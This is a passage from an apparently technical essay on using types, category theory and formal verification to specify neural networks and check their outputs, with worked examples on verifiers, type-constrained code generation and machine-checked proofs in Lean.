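Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that deep learning lacks a way to connect two kinds of description of a network. A designer can state a constraint, such as "shifting the picture shifts the output", or list the operations to perform, as programmers do in libraries such as PyTorch. Working out which layers satisfy a constraint is practical only for some kinds of constraint, and it is hard to tell from the code which laws a network obeys. Gavranović and colleagues propose using category theory, the general mathematics of composition, to connect the two.

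Their simplest example is a picture with two pixels. A linear layer that turns two numbers into two numbers has four weights:

f(x₁, x₂) = (p·x₁ + q·x₂, r·x₁ + s·x₂)

Suppose that swapping the inputs must swap the outputs. One can then calculate the result in two ways:

- Swap the inputs and apply f: (p·x₂ + q·x₁, r·x₂ + s·x₁)
- Apply f and swap the outputs: (r·x₁ + s·x₂, p·x₁ + q·x₂)

These agree for all inputs only if r = q and s = p. The law therefore leaves two free weights, each used twice:

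f(x₁, x₂) = (p·x₁ + q·x₂, q·x₁ + p·x₂)

For a longer row of pixels and a law about shifting, the same kind of calculation gives a convolutional layer.

The first layer of the thermometer network has this form, with p = 1 and q = −1. Applying ReLU to each number separately preserves the law, and the last layer gives both numbers the same weight, so exchanging the thermometers never changes the alarm. The law makes this symmetry explicit, but the rest of the network's behaviour depends on the weights. With p = 2 and q = 5, for example, exchanging the thermometers would still have no effect, but the alarm would go off in any warm room.

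Symmetries can always be undone, which many useful operations cannot, so Gavranović and colleagues extend the idea to data structures such as lists. A function f that processes a list one item at a time obeys two equations:

f(empty list) = r₀
f(item h followed by list t) = r₁(h, f(t))

A recurrent network is a function of this kind, with a learned r₁. Suppose r₀ = 0 and r₁(h, s) = w·h + v·s, with w = 1 and v = 0.5. For the list (3, 5), the network first computes 5 and then 3 + 0.5 · 5 = 5.5. It can process a list of a thousand items with the same weights, because the second equation uses the same r₁ at every step. Gavranović and colleagues also prove that the rules for copying a weight to several places follow from their general theory, so designers don't have to add them by hand.

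The paper reports no experiments, and one of its general correspondences between a single processing step and the full network that repeats it remains a conjecture. It expresses the hope that such a theory will eventually let people specify what kinds of arguments a network may use to reach its conclusions. That would bear directly on claim B, but the results so far determine only how a network reuses its weights, which is a much weaker constraint.

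### Compiling a type into a network

In *Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types*, Sargsyan (2026) builds a working network from a specification. A higher inductive type describes a space by listing points, paths between points, and deformations of one path into another. It resembles an equational presentation, with paths as the generators and deformations as the equations.

Suppose a robot moves around a room with two pillars. Loop a takes it round the first pillar and back to its starting point, and loop b does the same round the second. The type for this room, like that for a figure eight, has one point, two loops and no equations, because one cannot slide the route ab (first a, then b) into ba. On a torus, the surface of a doughnut, one can, so the type includes the equation ab = ba. On a Klein bottle, a closed surface with only one side, a trip round b reverses the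 direction of a, so the equation is bab⁻¹ = a⁻¹, where a⁻¹ is a travelled backwards.

Sargsyan gives a recipe for turning each piece of such a type into part of a network that draws the requested route:

| Piece of the type | Part of the network |
|---|---|
| Starting point | A fixed constraint that every loop begins and ends there |
| Loop | A small network that draws this loop |
| One loop after another | Joining the two lists of points, with nothing to learn |
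| Equation | A small network that learns to deform one side into the other |

The system draws abba by running the networks for a, b, b and a and joining the results. Sargsyan calls this a transport decoder. By design, its drawing for a combined word uv is the drawing for u followed by the drawing for v, regardless of the weights or the length of the words.

This is a clear exception to claim A. The parts have meanings that people can name, and the type supplies equations between them. The weights inside each small network remain unexplained, but people know what each network is for before training begins.

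### What the theorem about attention assumes

Sargsyan also argues that a decoder built on attention cannot meet two conditions at once:

- The output for uv is exactly the output for u followed by the output for v.
- Two words that the type treats as equal have the same output.

Suppose v and v′ are different words that the type treats as equal. Then replacing v with v′ cannot change what the decoder draws for u. But attention gives every position some weight, so the calculation for u depends on the individual letters of v. Changing those letters should therefore change the drawing for u, which is a contradiction.

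The theorem assumes that attention covers the whole word, that different letters have different vectors, and that the type equates at least two different words. The last assumption fails for the figure eight unless loops can be travelled backwards, so Sargsyan uses a second theorem for that case. The second theorem shows only that, for generic weights, the output for u depends on v.

The first theorem is too strong as stated because it covers every possible setting of the weights. If all the weights in the last layer are zero, the decoder can meet both conditions by returning the starting point for every word, but it is then useless. Sargsyan checked the abstract argument in the proof assistant Agda, but not the step from attention to unavoidable mixing, which is the step this example applies to. The second theorem avoids the problem because it assumes generic weights, which exclude such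 special cases.

The comparison is also uneven. A transport decoder draws ab and ba in different orders, so on the torus it satisfies the second condition only if outputs that can be deformed into each other count as the same, which the theorem does not allow for attention. In the torus experiment, Sargsyan's decoder gets identical outputs for ab and ba by always drawing the a loops first, so its output for ba is not b followed by a.

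Sargsyan applies the result to SCAN, the test of translating commands into actions. But in "jump twice", "twice" changes what the system does with "jump" rather than adding an action of its own after it, so a good translator has to let one part of the command affect another. Sargsyan accepts that transformers may learn to compose approximately, and claims only that their design doesn't guarantee that this will carry over to longer inputs.

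### Three experiments on loops

The experiments tested whether networks trained on words of one or two letters could draw the loops for words of up to ten letters. Sargsyan scored each piece of a loop by its Chamfer distance from the correct piece. This is the average squared distance from each point to the nearest point in the other drawing, so lower scores are better. The table gives the scores for ten-letter words, averaged over three training runs.

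| Space | Other networks | Transport decoder | With a learned deformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torus | 1.54 to 2.09 | 0.77 to 0.80 | 0.77 to 0.80 |
| Figure eight | 0.297 (recurrent), 0.537 (transformer) | 0.054 | No equation to learn |
| Klein bottle, words that use its equation | 1.96 (one network per route), 2.26 (transformer) | 1.52 | 0.82 |

On the torus and the Klein bottle, a built-in constraint made the transformers' loops wind round the surface the right number of times. Without the constraint, a transformer never produced such loops. Another baseline on the torus had positions derived from the type and 3.4 times as many weights as the transport decoder, but still performed worse than the decoder.

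The Klein bottle gives the best evidence that the equation matters, because the learned deformation helped only on words where the equation applies. On words with every a before every b, where the equation plays no part, the score barely changed, from 0.84 to 0.82.

The figure eight shows the largest gap but is harder to interpret. Chamfer distance, which Sargsyan also used as the training error, ignores the order of the points. The loops ab and ba cover the same two circles, so this error gives a network almost no information about which circle to draw first. The test, however, compares the pieces in order. This probably explains why the transformer put only 33% of the pieces on the right circle even for two-letter words, although its training error was close to the transport decoder's (0.0030 against 0.0023). The transport decoder scored 100% because the order is built into its design.

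The experiments support building composition into a network when people already know how the parts of the task combine. Sargsyan says the method still needs a suitable formal account of how language composes before it can be applied to natural language.

### Equations as training objectives

When designers cannot build an equation into a network, they can train the network to satisfy it approximately. Fan, Laakkonen and colleagues (2024), in *A Pattern Language for Machine Learning Tasks*, treat training objectives in general as equations of this kind. Their first example is the autoencoder. The sparse autoencoders that search for features are one kind, but in most others the code is shorter than the input. If an encoder produces the code and a decoder turns it back into the input, the equation is

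decode(encode(x)) = x

To get something that a computer can minimise, one chooses a collection of data and a measure D of how far apart the two sides are. Training then adjusts both networks to reduce

the average of D(decode(encode(x)), x) over the data.

Suppose that in every training example the second number is twice the first, as in (1, 2) and (3, 6). A code of one number is then enough:

encode(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + 2x₂)/5
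decode(z) = (z, 2z)

The input (3, 6) has the code 3 and is reconstructed as (3, 6), but the input (3, 1) has the code 1 and is reconstructed as (1, 2). The equation is exact on the training data and false elsewhere. In practice it is usually only approximate on the training data too, and a low average error can hide a large error on one input. If 999 inputs are reconstructed perfectly and one has a squared error of 10, the average squared error is only 0.01.

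The two-pixel layer with shared weights is different, since it obeys its law for every input and even before training starts.

The equation also does not determine what the code means. If the encoder returned −z instead of z, a decoder that reversed the sign would still satisfy the equation. If the code were as long as the input, both networks could satisfy it by copying what they received.

More elaborate designs add to the same equation. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder returns the mean and variance of a bell curve, and the decoder starts by drawing a random code from that curve. A second equation pushes the mean towards 0 and the variance towards 1, which prevents the encoder from removing the randomness by making the variance zero.

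Some objectives contain equations that cannot all be true. A generative adversarial network has a generator that makes images and a discriminator that should return 1 for real images and 0 for generated ones. The discriminator's training aims at

discriminator(generator(noise)) = 0

while the generator's training aims to make the same expression equal 1. A post from the CyberCat Institute (2025) remarks on how strange it is that this works, since no pair of networks could satisfy both equations. An equation in a training objective is therefore not necessarily a fact about the trained network, even approximately.

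### Editing a smile

The same post uses equations to train a photo editor. One network, get, reads an attribute of a picture, such as whether the person is smiling. Another, put, takes a picture s and a value v and returns a picture with that value. Besides learning get from labelled pictures, the networks should satisfy:

- get(put(s, v)) = v, so a change shows up when one looks for it
- put(s, get(s)) = s, so writing the existing value changes nothing
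- put(put(s, v), get(s)) = s, so one can undo a change

Fan and colleagues trained networks for this kind of editing. The networks could change the colour of a shape, turn one handwritten digit into another in the same style, and add or remove smiles. They come closer than an autoencoder to what claim A requires, because the labels give v a meaning and the equations connect v to the pictures.

However, the three equations do not guarantee that the rest of the picture stays the same. An editor could switch a person's hair between black and red whenever it changes the smile and still satisfy all three equations exactly. The smile would come out right, writing the existing value would do nothing, and undoing the change would restore the hair as well. The post acknowledges that one could ask for stronger conditions. The example pictures look sensible, but that does not follow from the equations.

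The post also suggests that interpretability researchers could write down the behaviour they want instead of examining how networks work inside. This may be good advice for someone building an editor, but it does not help someone who needs to know how a finished network works, or whether it will still satisfy the equations on unfamiliar pictures. Fan and colleagues do not expect to find a general method for translating a description of behaviour into equations.

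### Robustness as a type

A verifier, a program that tries to prove a property of a trained network, can give a guarantee for a whole region of inputs. One can write the property as a refinement type, which is an ordinary type with a condition attached. For the thermometer network f, the requirement that the alarm stays silent when both readings are within 0.4 of 4 degrees is

f : {(x₁, x₂) | |x₁ − 4| ≤ 0.4 and |x₂ − 4| ≤ 0.4} → {y | y ≤ 0}

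This is a robustness property, meaning that small changes to an input don't change the answer. For an image classifier, the left side limits how much each pixel may change, and the right side requires the original label to keep the highest score. *Neural Network Verification for the Masses (of AI graduates)* (2019) expressed robustness for a perceptron in F*, a programming language with types of this kind, and proved it with an automatic solver. *CheckINN* (2022) lists poor scalability to large or non-linear networks among the main limitations of robustness verification.

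A verifier might start by calculating bounds for the thermometers, layer by layer:

1. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ lie between −0.8 and 0.8.
2. After ReLU, each number lies between 0 and 0.8.
3. The output, their sum minus 1, lies between −1 and 0.6.

This does not rule out an alarm, because the calculation allows both numbers to be 0.8 at the same time. The verifier therefore considers two cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second ReLU returns 0, so the output is at most 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. If x₁ is less than x₂, the first ReLU returns 0 and the same bound holds, so the network has the type.

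If the type allowed readings within 0.6 of 4 degrees, the check would fail. Readings of 3.4 and 4.6 differ by 1.2 degrees and give an output of 0.2, which is a counterexample.

### How large a network can be

The best tools combine bounds and splitting in the same way, with much tighter bounds and graphics processors to speed up the calculations. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the problems that such tools now attempt:

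| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision detection (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Classifiers for small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,000 |

A network can be included even if the tools left some questions about it unsettled. Size is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, which depends on its design and on how large a region the proof has to cover. The team that proposed the vision transformers reduced them to two or three layers because transformers are hard to verify. These models classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and the tools check whether each image's label stays the same when every colour value can change by at most 1/255. Today's largest language models have thousands of times as many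 weights as even VGGNet16.

A verifier can have bugs. The competition takes 150 points off for a wrong answer and gives 10 for a right one, but the organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. If tools disagree, the one that reports the property as false has to produce a working counterexample, so a false claim of proof can go undetected if no other tool finds a counterexample. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, so rounding can lead to wrong results for cases very close to the boundary.

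A classifier that answers "cat" for every picture is completely robust, so a proof of robustness does not show that a classifier is accurate. The type makes a bound on the outputs explicit, but does not describe how the weights recognise a cat.

### A car that stays on the road

Specifications explain more when they connect a network to a system that people already understand. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated car on a straight road whose edges are 3 metres from the centre. A cross-wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step, and a sensor measures the car's distance from the centre with an error of at most 0.25. A small network, the controller, takes the current reading x and the previous reading y, and returns a change in the car's sideways velocity.

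The specification for the controller is:

if |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25, then |controller(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

The number 1.25 looks arbitrary, but one can work out where it comes from. At each step the model adds the car's velocity and the wind to its position. Combining the equations for two steps gives

next position = (controller(x, y) + 2x − y) + (change in wind) − 2 · (current sensor error) + (previous sensor error)

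The first term is smaller than 1.25, and the others are at most 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The total is therefore less than 3, and the car is still on the road. The next reading must then be within 3.25, so the same argument applies at every later step.

This explains why the car never leaves the road, and it uses only one fact about the network. Vehicle, the tool that the paper introduces, lets a person write that fact once and translates it into three forms:

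- an error function for training the controller
- questions for Marabou, a network verifier
- a statement in Agda, where people prove that the whole system is safe

The user can write in metres throughout. The network takes inputs scaled between 0 and 1, so Vehicle converts a limit of 3.25 metres into 0.90625 for the verifier. Daggitt and colleagues stress that training alone guarantees nothing, which is why the verifier has to check the finished controller. Agda then accepts the verifier's answer without checking it. Vehicle stores a digital fingerprint of the network file, so the proof becomes invalid if someone retrains the network.

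The division of labour is necessary because proof assistants cannot handle large networks alone. According to the same paper, the largest network verified entirely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons, while specialised verifiers could handle up to millions of neurons.

A later version works with four proof assistants. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, used it to prove the car safe in all four and, in one, to prove that a medical device with a neural controller remains safe indefinitely. They assume something very close to claim A, writing that a neural component "admits no semantically meaningful decomposition". Their method does not depend on this assumption, because the proof needs only the bound and would also work for a controller whose every neuron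 had a known meaning.

For the same reason, the proof cannot explain why the controller outputs a particular change in velocity. Many functions stay within 1.25 of y − 2x, and networks with quite different weights can compute each one. The specification explains why all of these are safe, but not why training produced this one.

The approach also needs a specification, which makes Vehicle hard to apply to language and computer vision, as Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues acknowledge. Partial specifications are still possible. For example, a bank can require that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score, all else being equal, without defining a good borrower. Checking this means comparing the network's outputs for two applicants. The competition's new specification format, VNN-LIB 2.0, can express such properties, which use the same network more than once.

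## Networks that produce typed, checkable results

Daggitt and colleagues had to verify the car's controller itself, because the car depends on the controller's next action. A network that writes a program or a proof is easier to handle, because someone can check the result and ignore the network. The network proposes a term, and a small trusted program checks whether the term has the required type. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) calls writing proofs one of the best applications for language models. It doesn't matter if a model makes up nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model must try again.

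Someone who accepts both halves of the critique of deep learning could still welcome a network that produces typed terms, because its results can be checked even though the network itself stays opaque.

### One theorem in Lean

Lean is a programming language in which people also write and check proofs. It relies on the Curry–Howard correspondence, so the statement of a theorem is a type and its proof is a term. Here is a complete theorem:

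theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A := fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩

In Lean, "Prop" is the type of propositions, and ∧ means "and". The statement A ∧ B → B ∧ A comes before the := sign, and the proof comes after it. A person would write the statement, and a network could propose the proof.

The part of Lean that decides whether to accept a proof is called the kernel. For this theorem it has little to do:

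1. Assume h is evidence for "A and B".
2. Then h.1, the first member of h, is evidence for A, and h.2 is evidence for B.
3. The pair ⟨h.2, h.1⟩ is therefore evidence for "B and A".
4. So the function from h to this pair has the type A ∧ B → B ∧ A. This is the statement, and the kernel accepts the proof.

Suppose the network had proposed fun h => ⟨h.1, h.2⟩ instead. The first member of the new pair has to be evidence for B, but h.1 is evidence for A, so Lean reports a type mismatch at h.1, and the network can use the error message in its next attempt. Lean's front end, which fills in details that people leave out, would catch this mistake first, but the kernel would also reject the term if it got that far.

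A proof with even a few errors does not establish its theorem. The forum post *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes a computer scientist who was convinced he had solved a major problem because Lean marked only a few errors in his proof. Programmers often deal with a bug by changing what the software is supposed to do, but nobody can repair a proof that way, because changing what it is supposed to prove changes the theorem.

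The kernel is small enough for people to write multiple versions of it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that versions exist in several programming languages and that a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another. This precaution is sensible because a kernel bug in the summer of 2026 briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*.

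### Checking code token by token

Lean checks a proof after the network has written it. One can also check while the network is writing. A language model produces text one token at a time, by giving every possible token a probability and then picking one at random according to those probabilities. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, add a check to this loop:

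1. Pick a token.
2. Ask whether the program so far, with this token added, could still be the beginning of a well-typed program.
3. If it could, keep the token. If not, set its probability to zero, rescale the other probabilities, and pick again.

*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) points out that ordinary generation is the special case in which the answer in step 2 is always yes. An ordinary type checker cannot do step 2 because it works only on finished programs. Mündler and colleagues therefore built a checker for unfinished programs in a large part of TypeScript, a popular typed language.

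In one example, the program has already turned a piece of text into a number called num, and CodeLlama, a code-writing model with 34 billion weights, has just written "parseInt(num". Without the checker, the model continued with ", 10)", which is grammatical but does not compile, because parseInt expects text and num is a number. The checker searches for operations that lead from a number to text and finds toString, a function that every number has and that takes no input. It therefore allows ".toString()", which CodeLlama generated once the checker had excluded ", 10)".

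In the programs that failed to compile, about 94% of the errors were type errors and 6% were syntax errors. Mündler and colleagues tested six models. The table gives results for three of them on 159 short programming problems, with four attempts at each.

| Model | Programs that did not compile, before and after | Correct programs, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 103 → 44 | 29.1% → 30.2% |
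| CodeLlama 34B | 86 → 28 | 41.0% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 17 → 2 | 79.6% → 81.8% |

Across all six models and two sets of problems, type constraints removed more than half of the compilation errors when the models wrote or translated programs, while ensuring perfect syntax would have removed less than a tenth. The constraints made the models take about 40–50% longer per program. They helped most with repairing programs that did not compile, increasing the number of correct repairs by 37% on average.

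The gain in correct programs is small and depends on the model. Across the two sets of problems, 99 more of Gemma 2 2B's programs compiled, but judging by the percentages, only about 15 of these were correct. For Qwen2.5 32B, 21 more compiled and 15 of these were correct. The constraint only removes programs that cannot be correct, so the model still has to be able to solve the problem.

In another example, DeepSeek Coder had to write a function that finds the largest divisor of n smaller than n. Its loop was correct, but the function returned nothing if the loop ended without finding a divisor, as happens for negative numbers. The checker blocked the function from ending there, and the model added "return 1". The type requires only that the function return a number, so "return 7" would also have passed.

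### Gavranović's objection

Bruno Gavranović, whose work with Lessard and colleagues derived layers from laws, thinks such methods intervene too late. In his April 2026 post, *Types and Neural Networks*, he notes that developers train most leading models to produce lists of tokens and treat type checking as a separate matter. He objects that constrained decoding, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, stops a model from saying certain things "without changing what the model wants to say".

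Suppose the answer must be either a character, written Left 'c', or a decimal number, written Right 2.5. The model assigns a probability of 98% to starting a list, 1.5% to Left and 0.5% to Right. The checker excludes the list because it has the wrong type, and rescaling raises the other probabilities to 75% and 25%. The output will have the right type, but the choice between Left and Right now depends on probabilities that totalled only 2% before rescaling, and such small probabilities may be unreliable. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, by Reddy, Walker and colleagues, describes the same problem. If a model assigns little probability to the valid continuations, constraints can lead it to produce text that is valid at each step but has the wrong meaning.

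In languages with richer types, such as Lean, no algorithm can tell in every case whether the beginning of a term can be completed to a term of a given type, so step 2 of the loop has no complete solution.

The alternative is to make the choice between Left and Right part of what the network learns. TechFeed summarises the contrast. In the usual design, a programmer writes a fixed rule of the form "if c, then Left, otherwise Right", and networks fill in the values. If c wrongly picks Left, a small change in the weights usually leaves the answer of c as it was, so the slope is zero and training cannot correct the choice. Gavranović uses three learned functions instead:

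- one that returns probabilities for Left and Right
- one that returns a character
- one that returns a decimal number

The network samples Left or Right from the probabilities and attaches the matching value, so every output has the right type. Training can now also correct the choice. For example, suppose the network computes a score s, the probability of Right is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and the error is −ln p when Right is correct. If p is 20%, s is −1.39 and the slope of the error with respect to s is −(1 − 0.2) = −0.8. One training step of size 1 raises s to −0.59 and p to about 36%.

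The idea grew out of the narrower question of how to train a network to produce dependent pairs that are correct by construction. In a dependent pair, the type of the second member depends on the value of the first. For example, a network built this way to produce a month and a day would choose the month first and could never produce 31 April.

Gavranović's main illustration is chess. GPT-4, with a reported 1.8 trillion weights, plays at the level of an average club player and makes an illegal move in 30% of its games. AlphaZero, whose training used the rules of chess, never makes an illegal move and plays far better than any human, with fewer than 60 million weights. GPT-4 has about 30,000 times as many weights, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of structure, because AlphaZero trained only on chess and searches many moves ahead, while GPT-4 learned chess as a by-product of learning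 to predict text.

The objection is right about constrained decoding, but developers have another way to change what a model has learned. In *Cyber Defence*, Metz describes how AI systems learn to write better Lean code through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The result of the check becomes a reward, which changes the model's weights. This is cruder than Gavranović's proposal because the reward applies to a whole attempt rather than to each choice within it. But it has already produced major results, whereas one reader replied to Gavranović that the new method would struggle to catch on without a working prototype that performs well.

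### Typing a model's reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and one can try to check this text like a proof. *Typed Chain-of-Thought* (Perrier, 2025) presents methods for turning the informal steps into a typed proof, where each step is an inference from premises of certain types to a conclusion of another type. If the whole text turns into a well-typed program, Perrier regards this as a strong certificate that the reasoning is faithful to the model's computation.

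Using units as types catches some arithmetic errors but not others. Suppose Ann buys 3 pens at £2 each, pays with a £10 note, and wants to know her change. Multiplying 3 pens by £2 per pen gives £6, and £10 − £6 = £4. A model that wrote "10 − 3 = 7" would be subtracting pens from pounds, which is a type error. But "£10 + £6 = £16" has the right units and is still wrong. To exclude it, the type would have to state that the change is the payment minus the cost, and someone would have to supply such a rule for every kind of problem.

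The claim about faithfulness is stronger than the type check can support. A well-typed text is a valid argument for the answer, but the model may have reached the answer in another way. Khandelwal and Pavlick found no trace of the film's director inside a model that correctly gave the director's year of birth. If that model were prompted to write out its steps, it might write "the director is X, and X was born in 1946", which would type-check. To find out whether the written steps affect the answer, researchers would have to change one and see whether the answer changes accordingly. The typed proof is more useful to a reader who only wants to know whether to accept the answer.

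### Proofs about software and Fermat's Last Theorem

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had used the propose-and-check arrangement to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") reports that Claude turned fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes, into mathematical specifications. Claude then wrote proofs that 239 entry points in the libraries cannot crash under stated conditions, and Rocq, a proof assistant like Lean, checked the proofs.

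The proofs are about compiled machine code for RISC-V chips rather than source code. A compiler bug therefore cannot invalidate them, as it might have invalidated the proof that the bank's program kept applications confidential. When Claude found a bug, it repaired the library and proved the property for the new version. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, so ordinary tests were unlikely to find it. The guarantees cover only single-threaded programs in a simulated Linux environment, and only the properties stated in the specifications.

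A month earlier, Anthropic had published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, after reviewers found a gap in an earlier version that took a year to repair. Mathematicians had expected translating the proof into Lean to take years. Dozens of Claude agents finished it in 11 days, and the result has 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

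The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded after switching to a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a group at Columbia University, describes it as a unified tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. Prove2Me stores statements and proofs in separate files, so an agent can use a theorem after reading only its statement and leave the proof to another agent. A person occasionally suggested what to do next, such as finishing a theorem of Mazur's.

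This proof has the structure that, according to claim A, networks lack. Its parts average about 440 lines, and each has an exact meaning and contributes to the whole only through its statement. But all of that structure is in the output, so it doesn't show whether the network that wrote the proof has parts with meanings.

### Choosing the right specification

The kernel checks that a proof matches its statement, but someone still has to check that the statement means what was intended. This was easy for Fermat's Last Theorem because the statement fits on one line. A separate program confirmed that the statement matched the version in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. Someone also has to check for hidden assumptions. For example, Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and then treats the statement as proved. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem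 in Lean* reports that the finished proof contains no "sorry" and depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Even a short specification can be wrong. Suppose a program has to report whether two thermometer readings, x and y, are equal, and its specification requires the answer "yes" exactly when x − y = 0. If the readings are natural numbers, Lean evaluates 3 − 5 to 0, since there are no negative natural numbers. The specification then requires "yes" for readings of 3 and 5, and Lean's kernel will accept a proof that a program meets the specification.

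Most software has no written specification. Metz notes that someone has to write one before an AI system can prove anything, and that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using a program.

An experiment by Anthropic suggests how much depends on the specification. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs with 21 known bugs. In one method, the model tried to prove informally that the code was correct and looked for places where the proof failed. It found 8 of the bugs when it had to infer from the code what rule the program should obey, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule. The code and the model were the same in both conditions, so the improvement came from knowing the rule. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect,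 because the researchers supplied the very rule that each bug broke, which also hinted at where to look.

A proof about a program also doesn't cover the system the program runs on. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Kirancodes tested a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and found a buffer overflow (writing past the end of a block of memory). The overflow was in Lean's runtime, the software that runs Lean programs, which the proof did not cover. The Ethereum Foundation, which uses Lean to verify software for its blockchain, lists what its users still have to trust, including the theorem statements, the axioms, the description of the chip, and the tools that translate code into Lean.

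### Correct proofs that people do not understand

If the specification is right and the proof is valid, the check justifies accepting the result, which is one meaning of "why". It does not explain why the network produced this proof, since the kernel would accept the same term from a person or from a program that typed symbols at random until something worked. Anthropic published excerpts of the reasoning that Claude's agents wrote while working on Fermat's Last Theorem, but nobody has checked these excerpts against what happened inside the network.

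A valid proof need not make clear why the theorem is true either. Take the statement that for every n below 100, the first n odd numbers add up to n². One proof calculates all the sums. Another observes that the next odd number is always 2n + 1, and that

n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)²

so each sum grows from one square to the next. The kernel accepts both proofs, but only the observation gives a reader a reason, and it also shows that the limit of 100 is irrelevant. The type is the same in both cases, so whatever makes the second proof more explanatory must be in the term, and the term is the part that the pairing of term and type presented as a mere "how".

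In an enormous proof, a reason of this kind may be present but hard to find. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof has roughly 17 million lines of Lean. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem* (2026) recounts that Alpöge also tried producing a version in ordinary prose, which passed 250,000 pages, and that he released only the Lean code with a four-page note. The note describes the main new idea, a long chain of constructions called theta lifts, so experts have somewhere to start. They had a better starting point with Fermat's Last Theorem, because Claude followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument, which mathematicians already understood. Kevin Buzzard, who leads the human effort to formalise that theorem, told The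 Next Web that we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's version. Anthropic does not think that a formal proof should replace an exposition that people can follow.

Theoretical computer scientists have had to make rules based on this distinction. STOC, one of their leading conferences, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026 and expected 1,200 to 1,600 or more for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes its new rules to AI tools, which now let people write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the field, or why anyone cares. Such authors probably could not explain their result or answer basic questions about it at the conference.

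The rules for 2027 allow AI if authors disclose any substantial use. They limit each author to five submissions and make the papers public under the authors' names. According to STOC's *Call for Papers*, every listed author must be human. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work, and STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require the video to reflect the authors' own understanding.

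The committee treats understanding as something to test separately from correctness. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. If a correct proof guaranteed that its authors understood why the result holds, the video would be pointless, since the proof is already in the paper. The rules are evidence of what 99 experts on the committee expected, but they don't measure how many authors fail to understand their papers. An author's failure to explain a proof also doesn't show that nobody could explain it.
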